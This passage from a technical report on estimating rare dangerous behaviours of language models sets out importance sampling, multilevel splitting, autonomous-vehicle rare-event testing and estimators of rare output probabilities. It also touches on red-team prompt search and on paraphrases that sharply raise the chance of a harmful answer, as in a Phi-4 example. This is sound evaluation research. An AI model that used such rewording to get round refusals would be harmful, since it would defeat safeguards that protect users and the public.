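p̂ = (199 × 0.000001 + 0.02) / 200 ≈ 0.0001

A single rationale supplies 99% of the total. Without it, the estimate would be 0.000001, a hundred times lower. The standard error calculated from these 200 readings is about 0.0001, as large as the estimate.

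The more worrying outcome is that the sample contains no dangerous rationale. Suppose one rationale in 1,000 is dangerous, so the true rate is about 0.000021. A sample of 200 will contain none of them 82% of the time. The evaluator will then see 200 nearly identical readings and report a rate of 0.000001 with a tiny standard error, which is about 20 times too low. Close agreement among the readings is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right. When one or two readings dominate the estimate, the evaluator can at least see that and report it.

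If one rationale in 200 is dangerous, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 rationales, compared with about 990,000 runs for counting. To do much better, the evaluator has to draw dangerous rationales more often than the target model does and reweight whole responses to correct for the oversampling.

### Events defined by a single token

In free text there is no fixed position at which to read the answer. Yang and colleagues dealt with a simple case, in which the event is that a particular token v appears anywhere in a response of L tokens. For one sampled response, their estimate is

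p̂ = Σ P(v | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁) × [1 if v has not yet appeared, otherwise 0]

with the sum over positions ℓ from 1 to L. They average this over many responses. For example, if v had probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 at the three steps of a response and never came up, the estimate from that response is 0.007. If v came up at the second step, the estimate is 0.003, because later steps no longer count.

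The formula is unbiased. Since v can first appear at only one position, the probability that it appears at all is the sum of the probabilities that it first appears at each position. At each position, the formula replaces the random draw of v with the probability of drawing it, as the averaging method does for the answer letter.

Yang and colleagues needed accurate probabilities for very rare events to test other estimators against. The table gives the rarest event of each of four kinds. The last column shows how many runs it would take to get the same relative error by counting.

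| Event | Responses sampled | Probability | Relative error | Runs needed by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 (GPT-2 Small) | 1,024,000 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% | about 4.6 trillion |
| One token within 10 (Gemma-2) | 1,024,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32% | about 5.3 trillion |
| Three tokens in order within 10 (GPT-2 Small) | 512,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.16% | about 160 million |
| Text of 10 tokens flagged by a profanity classifier (GPT-2 Small) | 512,000 | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.07% | 512,000 |

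The single-token results are so precise because every response contributes to the estimate, whether or not the token appears. Even a very rare token has a small probability at each step of an ordinary response, and the formula adds up those probabilities. The same responses also provide estimates for all other tokens, since each forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

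The advantage shrinks as the event depends more on what came before. If the event is three tokens in order, only responses that contain the first two contribute to the estimate. For the profanity classifier, which scores the whole text, Yang and colleagues used counting instead. Even a single token's probability can be hard to estimate if the token appears almost only after a rare phrase, because a few responses would then supply most of the total, as in the example with 200 rationales.

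A recommendation to use nuclear weapons, written in free text, is closer to the classifier case because no single token amounts to a recommendation, and the word "nuclear" is as likely to appear in a warning. The formula would suit a simulation in which the model acts by issuing commands, if one token occurred only in the launch command. A similar formula works turn by turn in longer simulations.

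### Settings, arithmetic and access

The likelihoods have to come from the distribution that the program actually samples from, which often differs from the network's raw output. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 can cut the nuclear letter's probability from 0.0001 to about two in a million. For an answer of several tokens, the evaluator has to apply the temperature at each position, not to the probability of the whole answer. Ansari did this for 29 combinations of settings, using stored scores from one set of forward passes. Reusing scores works for short fixed answers, but when the model also writes a rationale, changing the temperature changes which rationales it writes, so the evaluator needs new samples.

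Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.95. Every other token then has a probability of zero. If a letter's raw probability after some rationale is one in a million, top-p sampling at 0.95 will almost certainly exclude it. The overall rate of the action may still be above zero, because other rationales could make the same letter likely. But an average of raw likelihoods would include many small contributions from draws that can't happen.

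The same model can also give different probabilities on different machines. Ansari ran identical weights on an Nvidia graphics card and an Apple computer, which used different 16-bit number formats. The most probable answer was the same in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons with random sampling. In one case, the two machines gave the top answer probabilities of 0.579 and 0.581 before truncation, but after top-p truncation at 0.95, one could produce 5 different numbers and the other 11. A discrepancy like this can make the estimated rate of a rare action zero on one machine and positive on the other.

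Ansari measured the difference between machines by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and found a median of about 0.017. This distance barely changes when the probability of a rare outcome does. If the nuclear letter had a probability of one in a million on one machine and one in 100,000 on the other, the distance would change by less than 0.00001. So it remains unclear how well different programs agree on very small probabilities.

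The 16-bit format float16 can't represent a positive number much below 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a program that stores probabilities in it will round smaller ones to zero. Guo and colleagues ran their models in that format but avoided the problem by computing the logarithms of the probabilities in 32 bits. Using the same program to sample the rationales and read the likelihoods is also safer, because otherwise the estimate mixes two slightly different models and may not match the true rate of either.

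The largest obstacle for many evaluators is that they can't see the likelihoods. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface returned log-likelihoods for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o, but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 offered no such function. Those models are no longer current, and access can change with each release, so an evaluator has to check the documentation for the exact model. In October 2026 Ansari still listed hidden distributions in closed models as a limitation. If a rare token isn't among the 20 returned, its probability is still no higher than that of the last token on the list.

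The averaging method needs only the probability of the answer letter after each rationale, so it would still be unbiased if the provider returned that probability but hid the rationale. The evaluator would then know that one reading in 200 was 0.02, but not what reasoning had produced it.

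## Rare-event simulation in autonomous-vehicle testing

Crashes are too rare for engineers to estimate a self-driving car's crash rate from road driving alone, so they simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and correct the estimate for the difference. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the formula for zero events, a self-driving car would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.25 per 100 million miles. A major software update could change the rate, so the count would have to start again.

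Ordinary simulation is safer and cheaper but has the same problem. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues simulated a commercial self-driving truck 2,000 times as another vehicle cut into its lane. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions, so the 95% upper bound on the collision rate was still 0.15% per run.

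### The simulator, the traffic model and the danger score

Rare-event simulation requires a simulator, a probability model of the car's surroundings, and a score for how close each run came to a crash. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built all three for a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The software under test controls one of six cars on the road. A list x of about 500 numbers sets the starting positions, angles and speeds of the cars and the driving style of the other five. The driving styles come from neural networks trained to imitate recorded human drivers. The scenario distribution D is the probability distribution over x.

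The danger score f(x) is the shortest time to collision during the run. At any moment, the time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. The event is a score at or below a threshold γ, such as 0.14 seconds:

p = P(f(x) ≤ γ), with x drawn from D

O'Kelly and colleagues measured the gap from the centre of the tested car, so the score stays above zero even in a crash, and sideswipes get lower scores than rear-end collisions. The estimate therefore isn't quite the probability of a crash. In their example videos, two runs have a score of 0.23, but only one ends in a crash. The score still lets the researchers rank runs without a crash, and the search methods depend on that ranking.

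### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal would draw only event scenarios, in proportion to their probabilities under D. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but the cross-entropy method searches a family of simpler distributions for a close match. O'Kelly and colleagues used it as follows:

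1. Draw 5,000 scenarios from the current proposal Q and simulate each one.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1% of runs, or all runs that reach γ if there are more of those.
3. Weight each kept run by D(x) / Q(x) and refit the proposal to the weighted runs.
4. Repeat for 100 rounds, then choose the proposal whose most dangerous 1% had the lowest cut-off score.
5. Draw 100,000 fresh scenarios from that proposal, add up the weights of the events, and divide by 100,000.

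If the proposal is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the simplest form of refitting moves its mean to the weighted average of the kept runs:

new mean = Σ wᵢ xᵢ / Σ wᵢ

O'Kelly and colleagues also mixed in 20% of the old proposal, so that one unusual batch couldn't move it too far.

The cut-off has to tighten gradually because the event is so rare. At a rate of 12 in a million, 5,000 ordinary runs have only a 6% chance of including one event. But the 50 most dangerous runs still show which conditions lead towards it. The method learned proposals in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind drove 20% faster.

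The final estimate uses fresh scenarios because the researchers fitted the proposal to the earlier ones. Once the proposal is fixed, the ordinary importance sampling estimate is unbiased even if the fit was crude, provided the support condition holds.

The table shows results for a version of the driving software that used laser range data and no camera. Each entry is the estimated number of events per million runs, with its standard error.

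| Threshold | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling, based on the increase in the number of dangerous runs when sampling from the proposal. This doesn't count the 500,000 simulations used to train the proposal. If plain sampling had been given the same total of 600,000 runs, its standard error at the rarest threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. Their main test, on camera-based software, used far fewer training runs: 20 rounds of 1,000. After training, 50,000 new runs gave an estimate of 59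 ± 18 events per million at the rarest threshold, compared with 113 ± 46 for plain sampling. Giving plain sampling another 20,000 runs to match the training would have reduced its standard error only to about 39 per million.

The number of dimensions limited the gain. A weight over 500 numbers is a product of many ratios, and small differences multiply. Suppose the proposal shifts each of d independent normal variables by δ standard deviations. Then the average squared weight is

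E[w²] = e^(dδ²)

For a shift of 0.3, this is about 1.2 with two variables and about 3 × 10¹⁹ with 500. If most of those variables have little effect on crashes, shifting them adds noise without producing more events. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed the proposal to change only slightly. By contrast, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) reports a speed-up of around 10,000 times for a lane-change scenario described by two numbers, the other car's speed and its distance. The comparison is imperfect because the speed-up also depends on how rare the event is.

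### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids importance weights by writing the small probability as a product of larger ones. It uses a series of thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > γ, each more dangerous than the last:

p = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ γ | f ≤ L_K₋₁)

If there are five levels and a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next, the product of the five fractions is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Each fraction is large enough to estimate by counting runs.

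Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe a version that chooses the levels as it goes. With a survival rate of one in ten, the program simulates N scenarios from D, sets the first level so that the most dangerous tenth survive, and discards the rest. It then fills the empty places with copies of the survivors. The copies add no information until they differ from their originals, so the program refreshes them with small random changes, such as starting one car a metre further back. In the simplest scheme, it rejects any change that takes the run back above the current level, and accepts the others with probability

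min(1, D(new) / D(old))

After enough changes, the copies are spread over the dangerous region in proportion to their probabilities under D. The program then sets the next level and repeats the process until the level reaches γ.

In the ideal case, where refreshing makes all N scenarios independent, each level contributes (1 − 0.1) / (0.1N) to the squared relative error. The total over five levels is 45/N, so a relative error of 10% requires N = 4,500. With ten changes per copy, the procedure takes about 170,000 simulator runs, while plain sampling takes ten million to reach the same error.

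Norden and colleagues applied the method to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. The rare event they measured was a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which occurred in about one of every 10,000 ten-second simulations, or once per 1,250 miles. At that threshold, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. For events more common than about one in 1,000, plain sampling was better. They then used the failures found by splitting to train a proposal for importance sampling, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with plain sampling that used as many runs as both stages combined.

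The rate of one per 1,250 miles may not apply to real roads. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use. Norden and colleagues also note that their estimates are unbiased only for the traffic and simulator they assumed.

Splitting can also do worse than plain sampling on rare events. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on six problems, giving each method the same number of simulations. Their method, neural bridge sampling, replaces splitting's hard levels with gradual penalties, uses the slope of the score to guide the changes, and trains a neural network to reshape the space so that scenarios move through it more easily. The table converts their mean squared errors over ten trials into typical relative errors.

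| Problem | Numbers per scenario | True rate | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, model A | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
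| Car racing, model B | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on rockets with 100 random wind values but failed on a toy car problem with only two random numbers. The car's failures lay in a thin, irregular region where small changes rarely led from one failure to another. The shape of the failure region can therefore matter more than the number of random inputs.

The racing results also show why a buyer might want such estimates. The two models had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but model A failed badly about two and a half times as often as the other.

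### When the search misses a way to fail

A proposal that has learned only one of several separate ways to fail can produce many failures and still give a badly wrong estimate. Norden and colleagues found that OpenPilot crashed both in low sun and in heavy rain. A proposal that had learned only the low-sun crashes would have found many crashes but almost never simulated the ones in rain.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that when the search misses part of the event, the calculated error may not reveal the resulting underestimate. For example, let x be a standard normal variable, and let the event be x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.6. Its probability is about 0.00019, five-sixths of which comes from the negative side. Suppose the search has found only the positive side, so the proposal is a normal distribution centred at 4. About half the samples from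 this proposal fall in the event, and 10,000 samples give an estimate of about 0.00003, a sixth of the true probability, with a calculated relative error of 2%.

Arief, Bai and colleagues stress in a longer follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), that the estimator is still unbiased. A draw below −3.6 would have a weight of more than five billion, which would make up for all the estimates that were too low, but only about one draw in 70 trillion would fall there, so no evaluator will ever see one.

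In experiments on a two-dimensional problem with two main failure regions, a cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search with a mixture of two normal distributions did well, but an evaluator wouldn't usually know in advance how many distributions the problem needed.

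Their alternative estimates an upper bound on the rate rather than the rate itself. It assumes that raising any coordinate of x never makes the situation safer. If a run at x was safe, every scenario with no coordinate higher than in x must also be safe. The safe runs therefore define a region that contains no events, and the probability of landing outside that region is an upper bound on p.

The boundary of that region is jagged, so the researchers train a neural network to draw a smoother one. They adjust its cut-off until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the region known to be safe. An optimisation program then finds the most probable point in each part of the remaining region, and the proposal is a mixture with one component centred on each point. Because the search now covers a known boundary, it can't miss part of the region as the earlier methods could. Sampling error remains,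 but it is provably small with high probability.

The guarantee requires that danger increase in every coordinate and that the scenario distribution have no heavy tails (the first paper assumes normal distributions). In the researchers' driving test, a car follows another that randomly changes its acceleration 15 times in a minute. They describe this problem only as close to meeting the first condition, so the bound isn't strictly guaranteed even there.

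### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work finds failures without estimating their rate. After the 2,000 uneventful runs, Warner and colleagues used two search methods that add errors to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is. One trains an agent by reinforcement learning to cause collisions, which it did in 94.6% of 300 runs. The other trains a diffusion model on increasingly dangerous errors and produced nine collisions in 300 runs. Neither figure is a crash rate, because the researchers didn't reweight the runs. The second method found fewer collisions but is probably the better starting point for an estimate, because its failures were much more probable under the assumed distribution of sensor errors and more varied, while the first method kept finding the same pattern. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies a similar approach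 to a simulated intersection, with the goal of modeling the whole distribution of failures.

Other researchers have worked on making the traffic model realistic. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) fit a model of ordinary traffic to recorded driving and then add hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each hazard has a trigger condition and a probability set to match real crash statistics. A learned policy then makes hazards more frequent during testing. The researchers report that this speeds up estimates of crash rates by 1,000 to 100,000 times, far more than O'Kelly and colleagues achieved. One likely reason is that the method changes the probabilities of particular hazards and leaves most of the traffic unchanged, which keeps the importance weights from becoming extreme.

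Recent work has also made progress on missed failure regions and on guarantees. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with a mixture of proposals that can cover several failure regions, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 0.01 down to 0.00001. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimator with error guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

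In the review *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry practitioners said that they already used techniques similar to splitting, but that scenarios with many dimensions were a key limitation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that these reflect real-world outcomes. It also describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct, because the other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect the tested car's driving.

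### Conditions for using these methods on language models

The methods transfer to language models only if there is a justified distribution over scenarios, a score that measures progress towards the event, and a manageable number of dimensions. A crisis simulation has no justified distribution and only rough substitutes for the score. The number of dimensions is manageable only if the evaluator restricts what can vary.

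Traffic researchers can fit D to recorded driving and check it against crash statistics. There is no comparable record of nuclear crises, or of the prompts a staff would write during one. An evaluator can assume a distribution and see how much the estimate changes under others, but a more efficient estimator doesn't make the assumed distribution more accurate. This problem doesn't arise if the evaluator wants the rate for one fixed prompt, because all the randomness then comes from the model's own sampling. When token likelihoods are available, the sampling probabilities are known exactly, which makes a language model easier to study than traffic in this respect.

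Time to collision works as a score because a car usually has a near miss before it crashes. When a model answers with a single letter, the probability of the letter for the nuclear option can serve as the score, since it is above zero even when the model chooses another letter. For free text, a judge could rate how far a response escalates, and in a game the evaluator could use the rung the model has reached on the escalation ladder. These scores would work poorly if the model sometimes goes straight from diplomacy to a nuclear strike, because splitting would discard many of the calm runs at the first level, including those that were about to end in a strike. Copying half-finished responses or games has the same problem.

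Another problem is that a language model at temperature 1 can answer the same prompt differently on every run, whereas Norden and colleagues modified OpenPilot so that the same scenario would give the same result each time. If even the most dangerous prompt leads to a nuclear recommendation only once in 1,000 runs, a single run gives little information about how dangerous that prompt is. The evaluator needs likelihoods, many runs per prompt, or a method that treats every sampled token as part of x, which adds hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

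A crisis written from a template with a few blanks varies in only a few dimensions, so importance sampling over the ways of filling them in may be practical. Free changes to the wording are harder, because a prompt has no equivalent of a small change like moving a car back by a metre. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and Touchent found that even translating a prompt can greatly change the launch rate. If similar prompts often have such different rates, the refreshed copies in splitting will keep falling out of the dangerous region, as they did with the toy car.

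## Importance sampling over variations of the scenario

An average rate over many crises depends on two random draws, the crisis and the model's answer to it. An evaluator can apply importance sampling to the first by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur under the scenario distribution D. Within each scenario, the evaluator can use any estimator, such as counting the runs in which the model takes the action or averaging the probability of the nuclear letter over sampled rationales.

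### Two levels of sampling

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N scenarios from a proposal Q.
2. In each scenario x, compute an inner estimate p̂(x) of the event's probability.
3. Multiply each inner estimate by the importance weight D(x) / Q(x) and average the results.

p̂(D) = (1/N) Σ [D(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] p̂(xᵢ)

If every inner estimate is unbiased, the result is too. For a given scenario, p̂(x) equals p(x) on average over repetitions, so the expected value of each term is

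Σ Q(x) × [D(x) / Q(x)] × p(x) = Σ D(x) p(x) = p(D)

The proposal cancels, provided that it meets the support condition. The inner estimates don't have to be accurate. A single run per scenario, scored 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, is enough. With R runs in total and m runs per scenario, the variance is

(m × V₁ + V₂) / R

where V₁ is the variance of the weighted true rates across scenarios, and V₂ is the average variance of a single weighted run within a scenario. This rises with m. If new scenarios cost nothing extra, one run in each of many scenarios therefore gives a more precise average than many runs in a few. Repeating a scenario is still useful for finding out which scenarios are dangerous.

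The proof works because the estimate is a weighted sum of the inner estimates. Noise in the inner estimates biases quantities that are not such sums, including threshold counts, maxima and logarithms. Suppose that 1,000 scenarios all have a true rate of 0.001, and the evaluator runs each one 100 times. No scenario has a true rate above a threshold of 0.005, but one event in 100 runs gives an estimate of 0.01, so about 9.5% of the scenarios will appear to be above it. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be at least 0.02, or 20 times the true maximum, in about 99% of repetitions. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, and here it is undefined for the roughly 90% of scenarios with no events. These problems shrink with more runs per scenario, but not with more scenarios.

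### Why the scenario distribution matters

Suppose that 99% of scenarios have a rate of 0.000001 and the other 1% have a rate of 0.01. The average is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

and the dangerous class supplies 99% of it. The evaluator draws half of the scenarios from each class. The weights are then 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for the safe class and 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for the dangerous one. Without them, the estimate would be about 0.005, fifty times too high. With them, and with one run per scenario, a relative error of 10% takes about 39,000 runs, compared with about 990,000 for plain sampling from D. An even split happens to be close to the best possible one here. Events in the safe class are very rare, but each carries 99 times the weight of an event in the dangerous class, so neglecting the safe class would make the estimate noisier.

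Now suppose that the dangerous class makes up only 0.1% of scenarios. The model behaves exactly as before, but the average falls about ninefold, to 0.000011. The evaluator doesn't need any new runs to see this, because the same results can take new weights:

| Share of dangerous scenarios | Weight, safe class | Weight, dangerous class | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
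| 1% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.000011 |
| 0.01% | 1.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

The standard error reflects only sampling noise. An evaluator could report 0.0001 with a relative error of 10% and still be wrong by a factor of nine because they guessed wrong about how common one kind of crisis is. So the evaluator has to defend the scenario distribution with evidence, such as the prompts that staff wrote in past exercises or specialists' estimates of how often each kind of crisis arises. Where there is little evidence, it seems better to publish the rate for each class, so that readers who disagree about the shares can apply their own. Once the sampling error is small enough, better estimates of the shares will improve the answer more than further runs.

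The weights are easy to compute with a template. Suppose D gives a 5% chance that the adversary has already used a tactical nuclear weapon and, independently, a 20% chance that the leader must decide within the hour. If the proposal raises both to 50%, a scenario with both features has weight (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04.

### Prompts found by search

Red-teamers look for prompts that make a model misbehave, and optimisation programs can do this automatically. A crisis prompt found this way can prove that the model is capable of recommending a strike, but including it in the average requires the weight D(x)/Q(x), and the evaluator usually knows neither probability. D(x) is the probability that exactly this prompt would come up in use. Q(x) is the probability that the search would have arrived at it, which depends on every edit the searcher tried and rejected.

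If D is a formal distribution, D(x) p(x) is a lower bound on the average rate, but for a prompt of a hundred freely chosen words the bound is far too small to be useful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss failures when it searches the wrong kind of input.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the weights. They also suggest using a separate generative model to define the input distribution. For crises, D could be the distribution of texts that a language model writes when asked for a typical crisis, and Q the distribution when it is asked for an especially tense one. The probability of a text under either distribution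 would then be a product of token likelihoods. However, the estimate would describe the crises that this model writes, and someone would still have to argue that they resemble real ones. The weights could also become extreme over texts of several hundred tokens, as they did for O'Kelly and colleagues with 500 traffic variables.

### Random inputs and a single output token

Wu and Hilton, at ARC, tested their estimators on input distributions that they could write down exactly. Each input was a string of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or scraps of Python code, with nearly all the tokens drawn independently. They ran three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on these strings and took the most probable next token as the output. The event was the model outputting a particular token. Because the output is not random, the inner estimate is exact.

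For each model and each of eight input distributions, the researchers chose up to 256 tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimator was limited to roughly 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Their first importance sampler (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It gives token v at position i a probability proportional to

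Dᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v) / T)

Here sᵢ(v) is the average amount by which placing v at that position would raise the target token's score, as estimated from the network's gradients, and T controls the strength of the adjustment. The sampler updates s after every batch of 256 inputs. It computes each batch's weights from the proposal as it stood before that batch, so the average stays unbiased as the proposal changes. In a crisis template, this method would raise the probability of the more dangerous entries in each blank. The proposal can't represent combinations of tokens, which matter when, for example, an output appears only if the last two input tokens match.

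The second sampler (MHIS) can. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and visits each input in proportion to D(x) × exp(score(x) / T). The total of this expression over all inputs is unknown, so the method estimates it from the same samples. The result is

p̂ = Σ vᵢ A(xᵢ) / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = exp(−score(xᵢ) / T)

and A(xᵢ) is 1 if input xᵢ produces the target token. A ratio of two noisy sums is not unbiased, although it approaches the true probability as the walk gets longer. It can also fail in an odd way. If every sampled input produced the target token, the estimate would be 1, however rare the token really was. So the walk has to include enough ordinary inputs as well as dangerous ones.

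The third estimator, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses ordinary inputs and doesn't search for dangerous ones. For 65,536 inputs, it records the network's activations, the internal numbers from which the network computes its output scores. It splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers, so the independence assumption limits its accuracy.

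They scored each estimate p̂ against the true probability p by

loss = p / p̂ − ln(p / p̂) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and estimates were often zero. So before scoring, the researchers passed each method's outputs through a simple formula whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities. The table shows average losses over the eight input distributions.

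| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate that is about four times too low or eleven times too high has a loss of 1.5, so even the best methods were rough. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. The clearest case was a set of prompts with a pattern for the model to continue, where MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS had a loss of 2.30 on the four-layer model.

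The researchers still think methods that don't depend on search are promising. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Splitting on activations and the penalty for a low estimate

Parulekar and Liu used the same models and input distributions to test a form of multilevel splitting. Their method, GA-AMLS, changes activations instead of text because splitting needs small changes, which are possible with activations because they are continuous. It first fits a heavy-tailed probability distribution to the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs. It then starts with 2,000 of those sets of activations and rates each by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. At each level it keeps the top 40%,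 copies them to get back to 2,000, and makes 900 rounds of small changes to them. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

The method estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may not match the real one far from typical inputs. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 11 of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when the method used a normal distribution, compared with one when it used the standard heavy-tailed distribution. The method may also reach some activations that no input could produce.

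Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted formula in the earlier comparison, because an evaluator who knew the true probabilities wouldn't need an estimator. They score the raw outputs with a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. If ε is negligible, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low are penalized equally at α = 1.5, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest events.

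The choice of α can reverse a ranking. Imagine one estimator that is always 100 times too high, and another that is exactly right on nine targets out of ten but 1,000 times too low on the tenth. Their average losses would be:

| Penalty | Always 100 times too high | Right on nine, 1,000 times too low on one |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| α = 2 | 3.6 | 99.2 |

At α = 2, the loss grows with the logarithm of the error for large overestimates but with the error itself for large underestimates, so the loss from a single very low estimate can outweigh the loss from all the others.

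The real estimators differed in much the same way. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates were sometimes far too low. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 on the three models, against 67, 54 and 47 for QLD. At α = 2, QLD had the lower losses, with 8, 2,017 and 857 against 670, about 20,500 and 4,547 for GA-AMLS.

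The advantage of GA-AMLS under the even-handed penalty is uncertain. The reference value for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ is based on about four expected occurrences, so its relative error is 48%. When the researchers dropped targets with fewer than 20 occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. GA-AMLS also takes almost seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over a second for QLD.

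Both importance samplers came last in this comparison, although they came first in Wu and Hilton's. Without the fitted formula, the samplers' many zeros count as severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a programming error that had made QLD look worse than it was. Their comparison is closer to what an evaluator would face, since an evaluator has no true probabilities to fit the formula to. But an evaluator can at least recognise a zero as a failed search, and can't tell from an estimate alone that it is 100 times too high.

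For nuclear recommendations, the right penalty depends on the decision. A ministry deciding whether to let its planning staff use a model would probably worry more about underestimates than overestimates. If it is choosing between two models, it mainly needs the errors to be similar for both, and an estimator that inflates the rarest rates most could hide a real difference between them. Nobody has shown that these rankings hold for large models, realistic prompts or events longer than one token.

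### Rewording the same request

A scenario distribution also has to cover wording. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a language model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The instruction was simply to reword the request, with no attempt to get around the target model's safeguards. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version, using importance sampling over responses. One of the original requests was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

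| Target model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
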